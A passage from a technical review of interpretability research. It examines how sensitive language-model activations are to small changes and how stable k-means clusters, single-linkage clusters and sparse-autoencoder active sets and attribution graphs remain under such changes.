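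*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) repeated the comparison with 1,000 changes of each kind, in steps of length 0.5. On average, the steepest rise came at step 41 for real targets and step 52 for random ones. The researchers also built artificial activations out of SAE features. Real activations had flatter plateaus around them than the artificial ones, even when the researchers matched how often the features fire and the angles between them. A list of active features therefore seems to leave out something GPT-2 responds to.

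The comparison of directions was flawed because a step from the original activation towards a target also subtracts part of the original, which has a large effect of its own. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replaced these directions with differences between two other activations, either both real or both random. Averaged over about 2 million tokens, the gap between real and random nearly disappeared. Heimersheim then noted on the original post that he was less confident in its result on directions. Giglemiani and colleagues had defined their directions in the same way, so the same flaw may affect their figures of 41 and 52. The finding that real activations have plateaus doesn't depend on this comparison.

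### Testing feature directions against their mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked the narrower question of whether a network responds more strongly to one candidate feature direction than to a mixture of two.

They mainly used Gemma-2-9B, with 30 starting activations, or anchors, each from the last token of a five-token text. They rotated each anchor at layer 2 and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The *plateau-breaking angle* for each direction was the angle at which the median movement over the 30 anchors first exceeded a threshold. The threshold was half the largest median movement that both directions in a pair could reach separately.

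For mixtures of two directions, they fitted the curve

(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₁)^p = 1

Here x and y are the distances a mixture has moved along each direction when the plateau breaks, and x₁ and y₁ are the distances that break it along each direction alone. If p = 2, the curve is an ellipse and mixing makes no difference. If p is above 2, a mixture has to move further than either direction alone to break the plateau, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) for an even mixture.

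| Kind of direction | How the researchers obtained it | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| SAE | decoder vectors of the 33 most active features in a published SAE | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO | automated search for directions with the largest downstream effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
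| Random-difference | average difference between randomly paired activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| PCA | directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |
| Random | directions chosen uniformly at random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |

Random-difference directions are the strictest control because they share the statistics of real activations but don't correspond to a concept. When the researchers gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. For contrastive directions, p was also above 2 in five other models and with different layers, thresholds and measures of response.

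The effect is modest. At p = 2.42, an even mixture has to go only about 6% further than a single direction. The interval for MELBO starts almost at 2 and overlaps those of all three controls. In a toy network with known features, the true directions scored 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them scored 2.3 to 2.6, so the effect could be stronger than measured if the candidate directions are imperfect. But preliminary attempts to find features by maximising p turned up directions that did not otherwise behave like features, so a p above 2 is not enough to identify a feature. The SAE result covers only very active features in one model. Because the analysis uses medians, the exponents describe typical responses to short texts rather than the plateau around any particular activation.

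### Competing explanations

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret their result as a sign of error correction. In superposition, each active feature also produces weak signals along other features' directions. To compute with these features, a network has to suppress the weak signals while preserving strong ones. A random change spreads over many features and stays below the threshold for each, whereas a change along one feature crosses its threshold. This predicts both plateaus and a p above 2.

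Plateaus could also arise without superposition. A well-trained network should give similar continuations for similar texts, which would make it robust around ordinary activations but not around random ones. This fits the sharpening that Janiak and colleagues saw during training. If such a network read information linearly along certain directions, it would be more sensitive to changes along those directions, but p would be 2. The measured exponents are evidence against this linear version, but not against learned robustness in general.

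Another possibility is that later layers pull activations back towards the region that real text occupies. Small changes that leave this region should then fade, while larger changes that reach another part of it should persist. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Pairs of real activations usually lay in separate basins, with a zone of rapid change between them, while synthetic activations with similar statistics tended to share one basin. As synthetic activations passed through more layers, they began to grow in length at the same rate as real ones. Moving English activations to the bottom of a neighboring Chinese basin steered the model's output into Chinese more reliably than adding a fixed amount to them. The researchers call the work largely exploratory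 and expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for the same token in slightly different contexts.

Neighboring layers might also cancel each other's output. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses the previous layer's output. This can't be the general cause of plateaus, because the two exceptions, GPT-2 and Phi, both have plateaus.

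### Does an unstable grouping describe something else?

Plateaus, regions where small changes to the activations barely affect the network's output, suggest an argument against groupings that change too easily. A grouping should describe what the network uses, so a grouping that changes within a plateau is describing something else.

A flat output is not enough to show that the network ignores the change, because the output would also be flat if the network detected the change and removed it. Patrawala and colleagues found that when they altered the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. An SAE that reads the activation between these layers may correctly detect content that the next layer is about to remove. Plateau experiments also usually measure the response only at the changed token, so they can miss effects on later tokens, which can read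 that activation through attention.

Whether a grouping should describe what the network uses depends on the grouping's purpose. An alarm for insecure code needs a feature connected to the code the model writes. But a researcher who wants to know what information an activation contains can reasonably group activations by something the network later discards.

Even if both premises hold, a single changed label does not establish the conclusion. Activations vary continuously but labels are discrete, so the label must change somewhere on any path from a clear case of one label to a clear case of another. Activations on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close together, so any method with hard boundaries will relabel a few borderline cases after a small change.

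This reply accounts for only a limited number of flips. Suppose margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and noise typically moves a score by 0.01. About 0.4% of labels should then flip, nearly all with margins below 0.03, and doubling the noise should double the share. If far more labels flip, many activations must lie close to a boundary, which means that boundaries run through regions where the data are dense. This can easily happen with k-means, which puts each boundary midway between two centers regardless of where the network's response changes. A cell boundary can therefore run through the middle of a plateau and separate activations that the network responds to almost identically.

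## Clusters of activations under small changes

K-means boundaries depend only on the positions of the centres, so those positions are enough to calculate exactly how far an activation would have to move to change cluster. The effect of refitting is harder to predict, because running k-means again on slightly changed activations can move the centres, sometimes a long way.

### Margins with fixed centres

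Suppose an activation lies at distance d₁ from its nearest centre, c₁, and at distance d₂ from the next nearest, c₂. A change of length r can add at most r to the first distance and take at most r off the second. The activation therefore keeps its label as long as d₁ + r < d₂ − r, or

r < (d₂ − d₁)/2

This guarantee covers every direction of change. It also covers any number of centres, since all the others are at least d₂ away.

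The guarantee is safe but can be far too cautious. The boundary between the two cells lies halfway between c₁ and c₂, at right angles to the line joining them. As an activation moves straight towards it, the difference d₂² − d₁² falls at a constant rate of 2‖c₁ − c₂‖ per unit of distance, and it reaches zero at the boundary. The exact distance to the boundary is therefore

m = (d₂² − d₁²) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖)

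With more than two centres, the margin is the smallest value of m over the other centres. The centre that gives the smallest value is not always the second nearest.

The French legal token from the toy network, (3, 1, 0.2), has squared distances of 2.04 and 13.04 to its two nearest centres, which are 5 apart. Its exact margin is (13.04 − 2.04)/(2 × 5) = 1.10, and the simple guarantee gives 1.09. The two values are close because the token lies almost on the line between the centres.

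Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and much of an activation's distance from its centre can lie in directions parallel to the boundary. Suppose two centres are 2 apart, and an activation is 0.5 from the boundary but 10 away from the line joining the centres. Then d₁ is about 10.01 and d₂ about 10.11, so the simple guarantee is only 0.05, a tenth of the true margin. The exact distance to the boundary is therefore worth calculating for real networks.

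When independent noise with standard deviation s is added to each activation value, the chance of crossing a given boundary depends only on the ratio of the margin m to s. The chance is about 16% when the margin equals s, 2.3% when it is twice s, and 0.1% when it is three times s.

### Cluster labels on changed images

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) ran k-means on image classifiers' activations at several layers and kept the cluster centres fixed. They described each image by the sequence of clusters it fell into, such as 2→5→1. They measured stability by *path agreement*, the share of layers at which a changed image stays in its original cluster, averaged over images.

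The network in this test sorted celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset into five hair categories (bald, black, blond, brown and gray). Kroeger and Bindschaedler added Gaussian noise to the photographs, not to the activations. Up to a noise level of 0.10, path agreement was at least 97% and accuracy at least 99%. At 0.25, path agreement fell to 90% and accuracy to 93%. At 0.50 and above, path agreement was below 40%, while accuracy fell to 73%. "Accuracy" here seems to mean the share of images that kept their original prediction, because it is 100% for unchanged images even though the network classifies only 87% of test images correctly.

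The researchers conclude that cluster labels start to change before predictions do, and they suggest monitoring path agreement as an early warning. The difference between 90% path agreement and 93% prediction agreement is weak evidence for this on its own, because the first is a share of layer labels and the second is a share of images. The CelebA paths have four layers, so 90% agreement means that an average of 0.4 labels changed per image. Between 10% and 40% of images therefore had at least one label change, while about 7% had a different prediction. This means at least 3% of images had a label change but kept their prediction, and the share could be much larger.

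Moving the picture had more effect on the labels than mild noise did. The table shows the results for 1,000 images.

| Change to the image | Path agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 10° | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Scaling by up to 10% | 90.8% | 95.5% |
| Shift by up to 5% | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| All three | 77.4% | 90.4% |

Shifting did most of the damage. (The paper's text attributes an agreement of 78% to a 10° rotation with maximal scaling, but its table gives that figure for a 5% shift with maximal scaling and no rotation.)

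These percentages don't measure how far the activations moved. A 5% shift moves every edge in the picture, so it may change the activations a lot. Agreement could be low because the activations moved far or because many of them started close to a boundary. To tell which, a researcher would have to measure how far each activation moved and compare that distance with the margin m.

Using more clusters captures more of what the network does, but it also tends to shrink the margins because it puts more boundaries into the same space. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a separate classifier to predict the network's output from the cluster labels alone. With five clusters in the final layer, the classifier matched the network on 81% of images. With ten it matched on 88%, and with fifteen on about 90%.

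### Jittering and jumping

When k-means runs again on changed data, its clusters can change in two ways, which von Luxburg calls *jittering* and *jumping*. In jittering, the centres shift slightly, the boundaries shift with them, and only points near a boundary switch cluster. In jumping, the algorithm reaches a different solution, and points far from any boundary can switch too.

Four points at the corners of a rectangle are enough to show how a small change can make the best clustering jump. The rectangle has height 1 and width 1 + e, where e is close to zero, and the points are split into two clusters to minimize the total squared error. Two points at distance s have a total squared error of s²/2 around their midpoint, so pairing the corners along the vertical sides gives a total error of 1, and pairing them along the horizontal sides gives (1 + e)². Every other split gives a larger error.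 The best solution therefore separates left from right if e is positive, and top from bottom if e is negative. Narrowing the rectangle from a width of 1.001 to 0.999 switches the best solution from the first to the second.

The two solutions have no pair in common. Each keeps 2 of the 6 pairs together, so chance alone would give 2 × 2 / 6 = 0.67 shared pairs, and

ARI = (0 − 0.67) / (2 − 0.67) = −0.5

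A negative ARI means the clusterings agree less than unrelated ones would on average. If each corner held a dense cloud of points instead of a single point, the ARI would be about 0, because pairs within each cloud would stay in the same cluster.

A fixed-tool test would not detect this. If the centres stay at the midpoints of the left and right sides, every corner is about 0.5 from the boundary, which is 250 times the 0.002 change in width that flips the refitted solution.

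k-means can also jump when the data don't change at all, because it stops at any solution that another round would leave as it is. In the near-square, both the left–right and the top–bottom solutions have this property. Suppose e is slightly positive and the algorithm starts from two corners picked at random. There are six possible starts. The two that use both corners of the same vertical side lead to the worse solution, and the other four lead to the best one. Two runs on identical data then disagree with probability 4/9.

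Running the algorithm ten times, as Kroeger and Bindschaedler did, and keeping the result with the lowest objective value would almost always find the best solution. This removes jumps caused by the starting points but can't remove those caused by the data, because in the near-square the best solution itself changes when e changes sign.

### What the theory guarantees for k-means

Theorists often set the starting points aside and study *idealized* k-means, which always finds the centres with the lowest average squared distance:

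Q(c₁, …, c_K) = average over all points x of min_k ‖x − c_k‖²

They define instability as the expected minimal matching distance (the share of points that change cluster) between the clusterings of two independent samples of n points. Von Luxburg sets out the main result, which depends on Q as calculated for the whole distribution that the samples come from:

- If exactly one set of centres minimises Q, instability falls to 0 as n grows.
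- If several different sets of centres tie for the minimum, instability stays above 0 however large n becomes.

When clouds of points sit at the corners of a perfect square, k-means with two clusters has two equally good solutions, so the result keeps switching between them from sample to sample. If the corners instead form a rectangle even slightly longer than it is wide, there is only one best solution, and idealized k-means settles on it once the sample is large enough to reveal which side is longer. Von Luxburg notes that some distributions need arbitrarily large samples.

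Neither condition refers to the true number of clusters. Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, so with enough data idealized k-means should be stable for almost any K, whether or not K is right. Von Luxburg calls this "distressing", although she attributes it largely to the assumption that the algorithm always finds the global optimum.

If there is only one best solution, the instability that remains comes from jittering, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Quadrupling the sample halves it. Multiplied by √n, the instability approaches

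Σ_{i<j} ∫_{B_ij} V_ij / ‖c_i − c_j‖ · p(x) dx

Here B_ij is the boundary between clusters i and j, p(x) is the density of the data, and V_ij describes the random movement of the boundary from sample to sample. Jittering is worst where a boundary runs through dense data, since more points switch sides. It is also worse when two centres are close together, because a small movement of either can swing the boundary a long way.

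Another inequality connects jittering with margins. Suppose that, except with probability δ, refitting moves the boundaries by no more than γ. Then

instability ≤ 2δ + P(T_γ)

where P(T_γ) is the share of the data in a band of width γ around the boundaries. These are the points with the smallest margins. The margins that decide a fixed-tool test therefore also limit how many points can jitter, provided that the solution doesn't jump.

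If idealized k-means is very unstable, its boundaries tend to run through dense regions. But a boundary through a dense region doesn't always mean the clustering is unstable. Theorists have built examples where the clustering is stable because the centres vary only parallel to the boundary. Von Luxburg considers these examples artificial and expects that, in practice, stable clusterings have boundaries in sparse regions.

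### Stable but wrong, unstable but real

In practice, k-means can reach different solutions from different starting points. Von Luxburg suspects that jumps between these solutions affect stability more than jittering does, since two separate solutions usually differ on many more points than two slightly shifted versions of the same one.

Like the idealized version, this ordinary k-means can give stable but wrong clusters. One of her examples has three round clouds of equal size, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7). With K = 2, the algorithm nearly always merges the top two clouds, which are 10 apart, rather than the left two, which are 14 apart. Repeated runs give almost identical clusters, but their ARI with the three true clusters is only 0.57.

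This stability depends on details of the data. When von Luxburg gave the top-right cloud 60% of the points and the others 20% each, k-means sometimes merged the top pair and sometimes the left pair. The costs suggest a reason. Merging two clouds with shares w₁ and w₂ of the data, a distance D apart, raises the average squared distance by

w₁w₂D² / (w₁ + w₂)

With equal shares, this is 16.7 for the top pair and 32.7 for the left pair. With unequal shares, the values are much closer, at 15 and 19.6. Idealized k-means would merge the top pair in both cases, but the ordinary algorithm can stop at the worse solution. Von Luxburg doubts that any useful general statement is possible when K is too small.

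An unstable result can also be misleading, because it can occur even when the data contain obvious clusters. Suppose the data form two well-separated Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds on a line. If K = 2 and each cloud contains one starting point, k-means ends with one centre near the middle of each cloud, with high probability. If K = 3, one cloud has to contain two of the starting points. Centres tend to stay in the cloud where they started, so that cloud ends up split in half. Each cloud is about equally likely to be the one split, depending on the starting points. Two runs that split different clouds have an ARI of only about 0.47.

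No run puts points from different clouds in the same cluster, so the runs disagree only about pairs within a cloud. The overall score doesn't show this. A researcher can count how often each pair of points shares a cluster across runs before concluding that an unstable clustering reflects no real structure. They can also try a smaller K.

The proof for two clouds assumes that every cloud receives a starting point. One procedure that achieves this with high probability works as follows:

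1. Pick about K log K candidate centres at random from the data.
2. Run one round of k-means and discard the candidates that attract few points.
3. Choose one of the remaining candidates at random, then repeatedly add the candidate farthest from those already chosen until there are K.

Von Luxburg expects similar results for clusters in higher dimensions, but nobody had proved them when she wrote her overview. She also limits the conclusions to data with roughly 10 true clusters rather than 100, and to clusters that a single centre can represent, not long or curved ones. Dalvi and colleagues found 1,000 clusters in BERT, far more than these conclusions cover.

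Choosing K by how interpretable the clusters look doesn't solve the problem either. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023), an early study of k-means on vision models, used each cluster centre as a direction in activation space. The researchers worked mainly with an early layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. They scored each direction by measuring the similarity of the five images that activated it most strongly. The k-means directions scored better than single neurons and directions from a sparse autoencoder. But the scores were no different for 128, 256 or 512 clusters, so they don't help in choosing among these numbers. They also don't measure whether another run would find the same directions, because each score depends only on the images for one direction.

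### Data that withstand every small change

Random samples and random starts show how a clustering behaves in typical cases. A stricter requirement is that it survive every change up to a given size. For a clustering method F and data with distances d, *perturbation resilience* at level α > 1 means that F returns the same clusters for any other distances d′ that satisfy

d(x, y)/α ≤ d′(x, y) ≤ α d(x, y) for every pair of points x and y

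The near-square, with e slightly positive, is resilient only up to α = √(1 + e). Beyond that, stretching the short sides and shrinking the long ones can make the short sides longer than the long ones. If the long sides are 1% longer, changing the distances by about 0.5% is enough to do this.

Ackerman and Moore (2016) proved in *When is Clustering Perturbation Robust?* that no useful clustering method is resilient to small changes on all data. A series of small changes can turn any dataset into any other with the same number of points, so a method whose answer never changed after a small change would group all these datasets the same way, regardless of the distances between points.

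They then relaxed the requirement and allowed some share of the pairs to change in whether they are grouped together. Any method with two basic properties still fails, including k-means and the common linkage methods. First, given three points and K = 2, the method groups the two closest. Second, copying every point the same number of times doesn't change the clusters. The proof uses three points a, b and c, with b slightly closer to c than to a, so the method groups b with c. A tiny change makes b closer to a, and the method groups b with a instead. This changes two of the three pairs. Ackerman and Moore claim that this share of two-thirds holds for arbitrarily large datasets. But if each point has many copies, the share in their example falls towards 4/9, because pairs of copies stay together.

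These failures occur on data with no clear clustering, so it is more useful to ask which data make a particular method robust. For k-means, Ackerman and Moore require that any clustering whose k-means objective is at most c times the minimum differ from the best clustering on less than a fraction δ of pairs of points.

To see why this helps, let C be the best clustering for the original distances and C′ the best for the changed ones. Squared distances change by a factor of at most α², so

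cost(C′) ≤ α² cost′(C′) ≤ α² cost′(C) ≤ α⁴ cost(C)

where cost′ uses the changed distances. The middle step holds because C′ is the best clustering for those distances. If α⁴ ≤ c, then C′ costs at most c times the original minimum, so it must resemble C. This argument guarantees robustness up to α = c^(1/4). The paper gives a more generous limit, √c, but the near-square is a counterexample. Its second-best solution costs (1 + e)² times as much as the best, so the paper's limit would be about 1 + e, whereas the solution already flips just above √(1 + e).

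Nobody can fully check this condition for a real layer because there are too many possible clusterings, but it is easier to show that it fails. The data don't meet the condition if several runs from different starting points reach nearly the same objective value but divide the activations differently.

Linkage methods need a different kind of structure. They are forms of hierarchical clustering that merge the two closest clusters at each step until K remain, and they differ in how they measure the distance between clusters: single linkage uses the closest pair of points, complete linkage the farthest pair, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. Ackerman and Moore proved that all three return exactly the same clusters after any change up to α if the data satisfy

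α² d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z)

whenever x and y belong to the same cluster and z belongs to another. In words, every point must be at least α² times as far from any outsider as from the farthest member of its own cluster.

This condition does not guarantee that k-means is stable. Suppose the data are one dense cloud and a single distant point, and K = 2. Linkage gives the distant point its own cluster. But if the cloud contains enough points, k-means can reduce the squared error more by splitting the cloud in two, and a slight change in the distances can move the split. In Ackerman and Moore's construction, almost half of all pairs of points can change between being in the same cluster and being in different ones. A researcher therefore needs to know something about the shape of the data to choose a robust algorithm.

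### Refitting clusters on noisy images

In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) ran refit tests on the activations of image classifiers. HOLE links any two activations that are closer than a distance ε and treats each connected group as a cluster. As ε grows, clusters merge until only one is left. This is equivalent to single linkage, except that HOLE records the whole sequence of merges instead of stopping at K clusters.

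Athreya and Rosen cite a theorem that limits how much this sequence can change. If no activation moves by more than δ, the distances at which clusters merge move by at most 2δ. But the theorem doesn't cover which points end up together. In the near-square, single linkage merges clusters at distances 1, 1 and 1 + e. If the width shrinks to 1 − e, the merges happen at 1 − e, 1 − e and 1. Each merge distance has moved by only e, but the two-cluster solution now pairs each point with a different neighbor.

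In the main experiments, Athreya and Rosen used a vision transformer that classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They clustered the final encoder layer's activations for 200 images, 20 from each of the dataset's ten classes, and repeated this after corrupting the images. They measured the clusters' global purity and per-class purity. *Global purity* is the share of images that belong to the majority class of their cluster. *Per-class purity* is the share of a class's images that fall in its largest single cluster, averaged over the classes. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three samples of images.

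| Images | Accuracy | Clusters | Global purity | Per-class purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95.8% | 33 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Light fog | 95.2% | 30 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Light motion blur | 93.8% | 34 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Light Gaussian noise | 88.7% | 58 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Severe Gaussian noise | 68.3% | 128 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

Light fog and light blur affected the output least, and they barely altered these measures. Gaussian noise broke up the clusters, but it also caused many more mistakes, so this result doesn't show that the clusters are unstable under changes with a negligible effect on the output.

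Athreya and Rosen conclude from the high global purity that noise breaks up the clusters rather than mixing the classes. But a cluster with one image is always pure, and if 200 images form 128 clusters, at least 56 clusters contain a single image. They also prove that splitting a cluster never lowers purity. HOLE uses the class labels to select which values of ε to display, with a score that gives purity a weight of 0.7. If noise moves the classes closer together, selecting ε with such a score will tend to give a smaller value, which keeps the classes apart but splits each one into several clusters. That could explain why other HOLE diagrams of the same network show classes merging at shorter distances under noise.

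Athreya and Rosen also changed the network instead of the images, by rounding its weights to 8-bit numbers. Accuracy fell from 96% to 94%. Per-class purity fell from 0.85 to 0.80 in the final encoder layer and from 0.71 to 0.61 in the layer before it. They interpret the lower purity as damage that accuracy doesn't reveal. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because another of their analyses gives 0.77 instead of 0.71 for the earlier layer of the unrounded network. That difference of 0.06 is more than half of the drop they attribute to rounding.

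Finally, they repeated the clustering on ten different samples of 200 unchanged images. After they filtered out very small clusters, the final encoder layer had 9 or 10 clusters every time, close to the number of classes. Without the filter, the count at the first distance they examined ranged from 18 to 52. These figures only count clusters, so two samples could both give ten clusters but divide the images differently. An ARI would test this if the samples shared enough images. The unfiltered count also depends heavily on sample size. In a separate test, it rose from 23 with 250 images to 464 with 2,000.

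## A fixed sparse autoencoder reading slightly changed activations

k-means gives each activation one label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives it thousands, since every feature in the dictionary is either active or inactive, and each of these labels has its own boundary. When an activation changes slightly and the SAE stays the same, some features may switch on or off, and the strengths of the others move. The size of both effects depends on the encoder's selection rule and on how many scores lie close to the point where that rule switches.

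### From a changed activation to a changed active set

A change passes through the encoder in three steps:

1. The activation moves from h to h + δ.
2. The score of each feature j moves by e_j · δ, where e_j is the feature's encoder vector (its row of W_enc). The scores depend linearly on the activation, so this is exact.
3. The encoder applies its selection rule to the new scores, and the scores that pass become the new strengths.

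The first two steps are continuous. A score changes by at most ‖e_j‖ × ‖δ‖, and random noise usually changes it far less. Deliberately chosen changes to an input can alter an SAE's readings more than random changes can.

Jumps come from the third step. For a TopK SAE, let θ_k be the lowest score it keeps and θ_{k+1} the highest score it drops, and suppose that no score moves by more than r. Every kept feature then ends at θ_k − r or above, and every dropped feature ends at θ_{k+1} + r or below. The active set stays the same if θ_k − r is greater than θ_{k+1} + r, which means

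r < (θ_k − θ_{k+1}) / 2

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, proves this half-gap condition but also requires the shift r to be smaller than θ_k, because Li's TopK rule keeps only positive scores. This extra requirement matters only when θ_{k+1} is further below zero than θ_k is above it.

Suppose the three highest scores are 1.00, 0.62 and 0.60, and k is 2. The second and third scores are 0.02 apart. If each shifts by less than 0.01 in either direction, the second stays above 0.61 and the third stays below it, so the same two features are selected. If the second score falls by 0.011 and the third rises by 0.011, they swap places. The second feature's strength then drops from 0.62 to 0 and the third's jumps from 0 to 0.611, so each strength changes by about 56 times as much as its score.

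The second feature's margin is the full 0.02 because its score would have to fall that far if the other scores did not change. The condition uses half the gap because two scores can move towards each other.

Like the simple guarantee for k-means, the half-gap condition can be too cautious, because scores often move together. A rise of 0.3 in all three scores, for example, would not change the active set. In the toy network, the English legal token (3, 0, 0.2) scores 0.2 for "dates" and 0.16 for "recipes", so half the gap is 0.02. The encoder vectors have length 1, so no change to the activation shorter than 0.02 can alter the active set. The exact distance to the boundary between two features is their gap divided by ‖e_j − e_l‖, which here is 0.04/0.63 = 0.063, about three times the half-gap.

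### Strengths that slide and strengths that jump

The other encoders respond differently to the same changes. The table shows the strengths each encoder produces for the original scores and for two slightly changed versions.

| Encoder | Original scores (1.00, 0.62, 0.60) | Second and third swap (1.00, 0.609, 0.611) | Both fall (1.00, 0.60, 0.58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00, 0.62, 0.60 | 1.00, 0.609, 0.611 | 1.00, 0.60, 0.58 |
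| TopK, k = 2 | 1.00, 0.62, 0 | 1.00, 0, 0.611 | 1.00, 0.60, 0 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.61 for every feature | 1.00, 0.62, 0 | 1.00, 0, 0.611 | 1.00, 0, 0 |

With ReLU, a feature's strength never changes by more than its score does. A feature can still enter or leave the active set when its score crosses zero, but its strength is close to zero on both sides of the crossing.

With TopK, an equal fall in both features' scores doesn't change which of them is active, but with JumpReLU it can push a feature below its threshold. A JumpReLU feature stays active or inactive as long as its own score moves by less than its full margin. When it crosses the threshold, its strength jumps, as with TopK, but the number of active features also changes.

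### How often real active sets change

Li measured these effects in SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two small open language models. Each experiment used two SAEs that read neighboring layers. Li changed the strength of one active feature at the earlier layer, let the model compute the next layer's activation from the result, and read it with that layer's SAE. Li repeated this for every active feature at 512 positions in held-out text.

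Across five pairs of TopK SAEs, removing one feature changed the second SAE's active set in 74% to 89% of cases. Removing a feature is not a small change, but weakening it by only 10% still changed the active set in 19% to 25% of cases. The scores at the cutoff were very close together. The highest score that missed the cut was typically only 0.008 to 0.018 below the lowest one that made it, so half the gap was less than 0.01. For comparison, activations at layer 4 of Pythia-70M lie about 13 from their mean on average. (Rounding to half precision should move a typical score much less than 0.01, which fits the near-perfect correlations in Yeung's fixed-tool test.)

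In the TopK SAEs, when removing a feature changed the active set, the features that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in strengths. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, removing a feature moved some other feature across zero in 69% of cases, but these crossings accounted for only 5% of the squared change. Counting only changes in membership would therefore make the ReLU and TopK SAEs look almost equally unstable.

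### What a changed active set does to a graph of features

Jumps of this kind cause errors in *attribution graphs*, the diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues pruned to find circuits such as the one for acronyms. An attribution graph estimates how strongly each feature at one layer affects each feature at a later layer. Let d_i be the decoder vector of the earlier feature, e_j the encoder vector of the later one, and J the matrix of derivatives for the computation between them. The weight of the connection is

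W_ji = e_j · (J d_i)

Multiplying this weight by a change in feature i's strength gives a predicted change in feature j's score. The standard graph applies these predictions only to features that are already active.

Suppose the graph correctly predicts that removing a feature will lower the score of 0.62 by 0.02 and raise the score of 0.60 by 0.02. The true strengths go from (1.00, 0.62, 0) to (1.00, 0, 0.62), but the standard graph predicts (1.00, 0.60, 0). Its error is 98% as large as the true change, so it is barely more accurate than a prediction of no change, even though all its predicted scores are right.

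Li's alternative, the *margin graph*, adds the predicted changes to all the scores, including those of inactive features, and then applies the TopK rule again. Li proves that the result is exact if the computation between the layers responds linearly along the change, because the predicted scores are then the true scores. Real layers are not linear. If the derivatives in J change by at most L per unit of distance, the predicted score of feature j can be wrong by at most

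ε_j = ‖e_j‖ × L × ‖v‖² / 2

where v is the change to the earlier activation. A feature is sure to have its predicted status if its predicted margin is larger than its own ε plus the largest ε on the other side of the cutoff. Li could only estimate L, from three points along each change. With that estimate, the rule settled 59% to 87% of predictions on held-out text, and none of those was wrong.

The table shows the median error of the predicted strengths, as a fraction of the true change. A prediction of no change would have an error of 1.

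| SAE pair | Standard graph, feature removed | Margin graph, feature removed | Standard graph, feature 10% weaker | Margin graph, feature 10% weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7, TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

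The last two rows use the same model and layers, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the selection rule. The errors for a 10% change are small partly because they are medians. Most changes of that size leave the active set unchanged, and the median gives little information about the fifth or quarter of cases in which the set changes.

A small margin is not enough to predict that a feature will enter the active set. On the first pair in the table, Li used several methods to pick the entering features, giving each method the true number of them. The margin graph's picks were right 85% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the inactive features closest to the cutoff. The features with the largest predicted rise almost never entered, presumably because they started too far below the cutoff. The margin graph loses its advantage when the change is large. When Li removed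 all 16 active features at once, the margin graph's error was 0.670, compared with 0.631 for the standard graph.

The margin graph's predicted strengths were more accurate than the standard graph's, but they predicted the model's behavior less accurately. Li wrote both sets of predicted strengths back into Pythia-70M and measured the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no effect would have given an average error of 0.237.

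The explanation lies in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. When one feature replaces another, the reconstruction moves by roughly the cutoff times the distance between the two decoder vectors, however small the original change was. With a cutoff of 0.62 and decoder vectors at right angles, this is 0.88. The activation itself may have moved much less, and the reconstruction error must then change to cancel the difference. In Li's TopK pairs, the features that entered and left typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the activation. Li's behavioral test inserted the new strengths but kept the old reconstruction error, so the error could not cancel the excess.

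Much of the switching at the cutoff therefore seems to change the SAE's description with little corresponding change in the network's computation. This evidence comes from one task and one pair of SAEs, but a similar problem appeared when Li predicted effects across two layers by passing the middle layer's decoded strengths to the next layer. The error was 0.884 for the standard graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. Passing on the full change in the activation instead reduced the error to 0.053.

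Li recommends running the model again if only the new strengths are needed. On a data-center GPU, rerunning it took 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds. Li does not determine whether reselecting features would help circuit searches find more faithful circuits.

Part of the apparent disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds can also come from which features fall just above the cutoff. Li expressed each feature vector of one SAE as a combination of a few vectors from another, then used the combinations to translate one SAE's graph into the other's terms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction of the original weights, the translation scored 0.85 when it could use all of the second SAE's features, but 0.47 when it could use only the active ones. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73%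 of the drop, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%.

### Paraphrased text

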